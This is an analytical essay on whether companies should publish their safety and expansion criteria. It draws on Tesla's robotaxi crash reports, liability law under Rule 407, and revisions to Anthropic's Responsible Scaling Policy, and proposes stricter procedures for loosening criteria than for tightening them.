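NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, including a short account of what happened. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to redact every account in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility described their crashes in detail. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to assess its progress and that disclosure would harm it financially.

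In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports without the redactions. They cover 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. Each car had a safety monitor on board, an employee who supervises the system. In eight of the crashes another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In five the Tesla touched something stationary, such as a metal chain, a pole or a parked tow truck. In two, a remote operator took over a car that needed help and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade. In one of the remaining two, a dog ran into the road, and in the other, a car with a punctured tyre hit a kerb. Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries.

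These reports are fairly mild, which fits Verrecchia's model, in which a firm may withhold moderately good news. Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla, wrote that the company had damaged its own reputation by hiding the context. But Tesla may also have wanted to hide the two crashes involving remote operators. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that other companies' remote staff usually advise the driving software rather than drive the car. Competitors could learn something about Tesla's operations from those two reports, though Tesla had already told lawmakers that its remote staff could drive the cars.

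There is no public evidence that the disclosure harmed Tesla competitively. Such harm would be hard to detect, because a rival that learned something useful would have no reason to announce it. But Tesla's competitors had been publishing the same kind of information all along, and Tesla kept expanding after it removed the redactions. Publishing a paragraph about a minor crash probably does little competitive harm.

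Tesla has a better case for keeping other data confidential. In March 2026 it answered NHTSA's questions about eight incidents and asked the agency not to release the material it had marked. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) explains that this material would reveal details of its software, what data its cars record and how the company investigates incidents. An engineer at another company could learn much more from those details than from a sentence about a pole. Still, the letter's paragraph on competitive harm doesn't name a rival or estimate a loss, so outsiders can't judge how much of the material needs protection.

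### How Tesla expands

Tesla doesn't appear to have published criteria for removing its safety monitors or for adding cities. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) could report only that it looked likely the cars in Austin were running without monitors in August 2026. The 17 crash reports don't help much, because a monitor was present every time and the reports don't give the total distance the fleet drove, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

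By November Tesla served riders in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* attributes this to lighter regulation in those states. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervise Tesla's cars because of California's rules. The public can therefore see how regulation affects where Tesla operates, but not what evidence the company requires of itself before expanding.

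Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that in October Tesla expanded its Houston service area to a rocket-shaped outline, with only 34 cars to cover it. Tesla had also drawn a joke shape in Austin in 2025. A street-by-street safety review would be unlikely to produce a rocket, but Tesla may have approved a larger area first and then drawn the rocket inside it, in which case the joke had no effect on safety. If Tesla had published a criterion, such as 1,000 supervised trips along every street before it removes the monitors, people could ask whether it had met that criterion throughout the service area.

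### What each disclosure gives away

Tesla could have published such a criterion without naming the next city. Some of the six items the freeway firm can disclose would help a competitor much more than others.

| Item | What a competitor could learn | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Which risks the firm watches most closely | Low |
| Threshold | Roughly how good the firm thinks its cars are | Usually low |
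| Counting rules | Planned roads, hours and weather, if the rules name them | Low if the rules are general |
| Results | How well the cars perform now and where they are weak | Moderate, and lower as the results age |
| Decision with reasons | Known faults and some details of the design | Moderate, but the firm can redact the details |
| Planned date and place | Which market the firm will enter next, and when | High until the launch |

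Competitors can infer something about a firm's performance from its threshold, because a firm probably won't announce a test that it expects to fail. Suppose a competitor assumes that the freeway firm wants at least an even chance of driving 3 million miles without an injury crash. If *r* is the number of injury crashes per million miles, e^(−3*r*) must be at least 0.5, so *r* is at most about 0.23. This means the firm expects no more than about one injury crash every 4.3 million miles. That is useful, but it is only the firm's own estimate, and the competitor could learn more from the crash reports that the firm has to file anyway.

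A competitor can't work out the launch date from the threshold unless it also knows how much progress the firm has made. If the threshold is 3 million clean miles, and the firm announces that it has driven 2.4 million and is adding 50,000 a week, anyone can calculate that it will finish in twelve weeks. The firm could avoid this by publishing the threshold before the test and the mileage afterwards. Some companies may not mind revealing the date. Aurora published both its completion percentage and its planned launch date, presumably because it wanted investors to see its progress.

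The location is harder to keep secret, since a competitor can watch test cars driving around a city. But if the firm publishes only general rules for counting test miles, the rules at least won't tell the competitor anything more. The firm can promise to match its test miles to the planned service, and wait until launch to name the roads.

AI companies could separate their disclosures in a similar way. A developer could announce that its safeguards must withstand ten days of expert attack before it widens access to a model, without revealing the model's features or release date. It would have to be more careful about publishing results, because competitors could learn from test scores how capable an unreleased model is, and attackers could use a detailed account of a successful jailbreak.

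The Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The company should still share more detail with governments or other trusted parties. SB 53 also permits redactions for trade secrets. A developer that uses either exception to withhold a threshold should explain what a competitor could do with it. It is hard to see how a competitor could use a rule such as "ten days of expert attack".

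## Whether publication makes criteria harder to tighten

Even if rivals gain nothing from a published criterion, the developer may later learn that it is too lax and regret publishing it. Suppose the freeway firm chose 3 million miles because it believed that human drivers have about one injury crash per million freeway miles. Halfway through the test, better data show that the human rate is one per 2 million. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without an injury crash can't rule out that the firm's cars crash twice as often as people. The firm would need 6 million such miles to rule that out.

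At 50,000 miles a week, doubling the threshold delays the launch by at least 60 weeks. It also makes a good fleet more likely to fail the test. A fleet that averages one injury crash every 10 million miles has about a 74% chance of driving 3 million miles without one, but only a 55% chance of driving 6 million. If the firm has announced a launch date, investors will want to know what went wrong. If it has already opened freeways in another city after a 3-million-mile test, riders there may ask why its cars are still using those freeways. A firm with an internal threshold would have to drive the same extra miles, but it could raise the threshold without having to answer these questions.

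A firm that expects published criteria to be hard to tighten may publish a vague or low one from the start. It could promise "extensive freeway testing", which it would never have to revise. It could also publish a minimum of 1 million miles and keep 3 million as its internal threshold, which it can raise to 6 million without telling the public. Either way, the published criterion would have little effect on the decision to launch.

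But most of the delay comes from the stricter test, whether or not the firm has published its threshold. Publication adds the embarrassment of admitting that the old threshold was too low. It also makes a lax threshold riskier to keep, because outsiders may notice it. Suppose raising the public threshold would cost the firm $20 million in lost reputation, while being caught with a threshold it knew was too lax would cost $90 million. Publication then makes the firm more likely to tighten if outsiders have more than about a 22% chance (20/90) of spotting the weakness, and less likely if the chance is lower. Anyone with the new data on human drivers could spot this weakness, but outsiders would be much less likely to notice one that depends on how the firm's software works.

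### What a jury may hear

A developer may also fear that if it tightens a criterion, people injured before the change will use it against the developer in court. If a rider is hurt in March and the developer raises its threshold in April, the rider's lawyer would want to tell the jury that the developer now considers its old test too weak.

In American federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) generally prevents lawyers from using a later measure that would have made an injury less likely to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The drafting committee gave two reasons. The first is that a later improvement doesn't amount to an admission of fault. As an English judge argued in 1869, people learn as time passes, and this doesn't prove that they were foolish earlier. The second reason, which the committee gave more weight, is that the law shouldn't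 discourage people from making things safer. Courts had already applied this principle to changes in company rules, so it would probably cover a raised threshold for expanding an AI deployment.

Rule 407 protects a developer only in lawsuits over injuries that happened before the change. If the firm raises its threshold in April and a car it approved under the old threshold injures a rider in May, the rule doesn't stop the rider's lawyer from telling the jury about the change. The judge can still exclude the evidence if it is too likely to prejudice or confuse the jury. A developer that tightens its criterion before anybody gets hurt therefore has the least protection. It can reduce the risk by applying the new threshold to the cars already on the road, which would also make riders safer.

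Lawyers can also use the change for other purposes. If the firm's chief engineer testifies that nobody could have run a 6-million-mile test, the rider's lawyer can show that the firm later required one. The firm can usually prevent this by conceding that the longer test was feasible.

Federal courts disagree about whether Rule 407 covers a change that is unrelated to the injury. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two medical cases. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later added a warning against wearing it for more than twelve hours a day. A federal appeals court excluded the new label and held that the company's motive for changing it was irrelevant. In a case about hernia implants, a district court in Ohio held that the rule covers only measures with a causal connection to the injury. If the freeway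 firm raised its threshold because of new data on construction zones, the Ohio court might let a rider hurt while merging tell the jury about the change.

Most states' rules of evidence resemble the federal ones, but the differences can matter. In the Texas Rules of Evidence, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* lets a court use a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect as proof of the defect. This probably wouldn't apply to a robotaxi firm that announces a higher threshold, because its riders don't buy the cars. It might matter to a company that sells self-driving trucks and writes to its customers to explain why it has made its safety tests stricter.

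Rule 407 doesn't bind regulators, investors or journalists, who can draw their own conclusions from a raised threshold. Publication makes such a change easier to find, but secrecy may not protect the firm much from liability, because people who sue it can usually demand its internal documents, including the threshold.

### What people criticise

Most of the evidence about how people react to revisions comes from cases where a developer loosened its criteria. Karnofsky says he always thought of Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy as a first version. He has been frustrated that many people consider it dishonourable to make any revision that binds the company less. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had seen revisions that way.

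This supports the claim that developers publish weaker criteria when they expect people to criticize later changes. But Karnofsky was worried about criticism for loosening, which gives a developer good reason to start with a low standard. A developer worried about having to tighten its criteria later should instead start high or stay vague. Karnofsky was also guessing what he would have done, and he was defending an unpopular revision at the time.

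Anthropic's promise about outside review is better evidence, because the company did publish a weaker criterion than the one it hoped to follow. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, promised regular outside reviews of risk reports only for highly capable models, although the company wanted to start them as soon as possible. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic had little experience of such reviews and might not find a suitable reviewer, so it was less likely to regret a commitment that took effect later. He thought the ideal trigger would be somewhat earlier, and partly blamed a lack of time. The weaker promise didn't prevent progress, since METR reviewed part of the first report within months.

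In November 2026 Anthropic faced a much more public attack for loosening its policy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's charges include the decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories range from AI safety researchers to people who want to build AI as fast as possible, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts their number at more than 1,000.

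The word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement also covers much more than the policy, including Anthropic's lobbying and its attempts to build AI that improves itself, so it doesn't show how much damage the revision did on its own. Anthropic evidently withstood the damage, since it went public the day after the statement appeared and raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. No developer seems to have faced a comparable campaign for making its criteria stricter.

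Publication can also discourage loosening in smaller ways. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky noticed that staff discussing changes to the safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. He thought this generally discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling them out. Staff who wanted to strengthen a safeguard would presumably find the explanation easier to write.

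### Aurora moves its observer

Aurora came closer to the situation critics of publication fear. On 16 May 2025, less than three weeks after Aurora's driverless launch, *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) announced that an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because they contained certain prototype parts.

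Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident its trucks were safe without anybody in that seat, and that the observer would not drive. He cited 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The miles add little to the argument, because even if none of them involved a crash, by the rule of three they would support an upper bound of only about one crash per 2,000 miles. Aurora's confidence had to come from the tests and analysis in its safety case.

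Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) called the move a "sudden reversal". A spokesperson replied that the media was confusing observers with drivers and that the move wasn't due to safety concerns or newly discovered technical problems.

Aurora's case shows that a company can attract bad publicity by adding a visible precaution soon after a launch, and why it may want to deny that the precaution was necessary. If Aurora had said that the trucks needed somebody in the driver's seat, people would have asked how it could have completed its safety case three weeks earlier. But Aurora didn't change its criterion, it acted because a supplier asked, and its denial may have been accurate. Keeping the criterion internal wouldn't have helped much, since anyone beside the road could see a person in the driver's seat.

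### Tightening that went ahead

Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards in public without apparent embarrassment. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Its policy already allowed it to err on the side of caution, so it didn't have to change its criterion or admit that the old one was wrong. It had judged that its previous, less capable model didn't need ASL-3, and could now say that Opus 4 might. It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

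Critics at the time mostly objected to things other than Anthropic's move to a stricter level. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* complained that the company had changed an earlier commitment, and Greenblatt complained that it had weakened the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch. This is not a clear example of tightening, because Anthropic moved its model up to the stricter level just after making that level easier to meet.

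Anthropic made a similar precautionary judgement in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus in which the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models", though it had written a day earlier that its newest model probably hadn't met the threshold. It declared this nine days before its shares went on sale, when a company might want to avoid alarming news. But the threshold no longer required a pause, and companies can get into legal trouble for leaving important risks out of a prospectus.

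Anthropic has also made its written criteria stricter. According to its policy's change log, it added a threshold in October 2024 for models that can significantly advance AI development, and another in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. These changes probably placed little burden on Anthropic at the time, because its models were not thought to have these abilities yet.

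Publication could therefore make criteria harder to tighten, but nobody has shown that it does. None of these examples involved a developer raising a public threshold in the middle of a test and postponing a launch it had already announced, which is when tightening would hurt most. A developer that didn't raise its threshold for fear of embarrassment would have no reason to disclose that, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. There is much stronger evidence that people punish loosening, but critics of publication shouldn't treat it as evidence about tightening.

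### Different rules for tightening and loosening

Developers could reduce the problem by making criteria easier to tighten than to loosen. They could let a stricter criterion take effect at once but require public reasons and perhaps 30 days' notice for a looser one. If the freeway firm announced this rule at the start, raising the threshold to 6 million miles would look more like a routine update and less like an admission of error.

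Anthropic currently uses one procedure for every change to its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic then publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. It can therefore loosen a criterion without advance public notice, and it has to wait for the board's approval even to tighten one. If tightening and loosening had separate rules, the officer could tighten a criterion immediately and ask the board to confirm the change later.

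Apart from any embarrassment it causes, loosening criteria may lead to more loosening, which is an argument for making it harder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives developers more reason to loosen them again. A notice period would give rivals and officials time to respond before a looser rule took effect, though it wouldn't remove the pressure to loosen.

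Immediate tightening works best for rules that bind only the developer. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which sets rules for customers, added controls for cases where the company's models take physical actions by themselves. Anthropic published the new rules on 8 October and put them into effect on 12 November, giving customers 35 days to prepare.

Unequal rules could also make developers reluctant to tighten their criteria, because a mistake would be harder to undo. If the freeway firm raised its threshold and then found an error in the new data on human drivers, it would have to wait 30 days before returning to 3 million miles. That is a short delay compared with 60 extra weeks of testing. The firm could avoid even this wait by announcing the higher threshold as provisional, set to expire on a stated date unless renewed.

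A developer would also need a way to tell which changes count as tightening. Suppose the firm doubles its threshold to 6 million miles but stops counting crashes that other drivers cause. It could truthfully announce the higher mileage even if the test had become easier to pass. If other drivers cause 60% of injury crashes, unready cars that average one injury crash per million miles would average only 0.4 that count. Their chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 9% (e^(−2.4)).

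One definition that would catch this counts a change as tightening an expansion criterion only if every test record that meets the new version would also have met the old one. A record with a single crash caused by another driver would fail the old test and could pass the new one, so the firm would have to treat the change as loosening. For a capability threshold, a change would count as tightening only if every model that reached the old threshold also reached the new one.

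During the notice period, the firm could expand only if it met both versions of the criteria. It would need 3 million miles with no injury crash at all, and 6 million with none that its own cars caused. If the first 3 million miles count toward both tests, unready cars would pass both about 1.5% of the time. The firm can wait for the notice period to end, so the rule would delay an expansion by at most a month.

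Anthropic's October 2024 revision shows how this could work for a whole policy. Anthropic added the threshold for AI development and downgraded an older threshold for models that can act and copy themselves autonomously. Reaching the older threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. If loosening had required 30 days' notice, the new threshold would still have applied from 15 October, but the older threshold and the three-month interval would have stayed in force until 14 November. At worst, Anthropic would probably have had to run one extra round of tests.

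The revised biological weapons threshold of May 2026 is harder to divide into stricter and looser parts, because Anthropic made both changes in a single definition. It could have applied both the old and new definitions until 25 June and treated a model as over the threshold if it met either one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so it would have had to judge the model against both. If it had published both results, outsiders would have known whether the change made any difference.

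Karnofsky objected to dividing a larger revision, Version 3.0, which introduced the safety roadmap and dropped the promise to pause. He argued that Anthropic couldn't sensibly follow both the roadmap and the old policy, because staff wouldn't know whether to work on the roadmap's achievable goals or the old policy's much harder ones. This is a good reason not to run two policies side by side for years, but a month of overlap would have done little harm. People who saw the new policy privately before its release had already asked Karnofsky many questions, and a notice period would have let everyone else ask theirs before the old promise ended.
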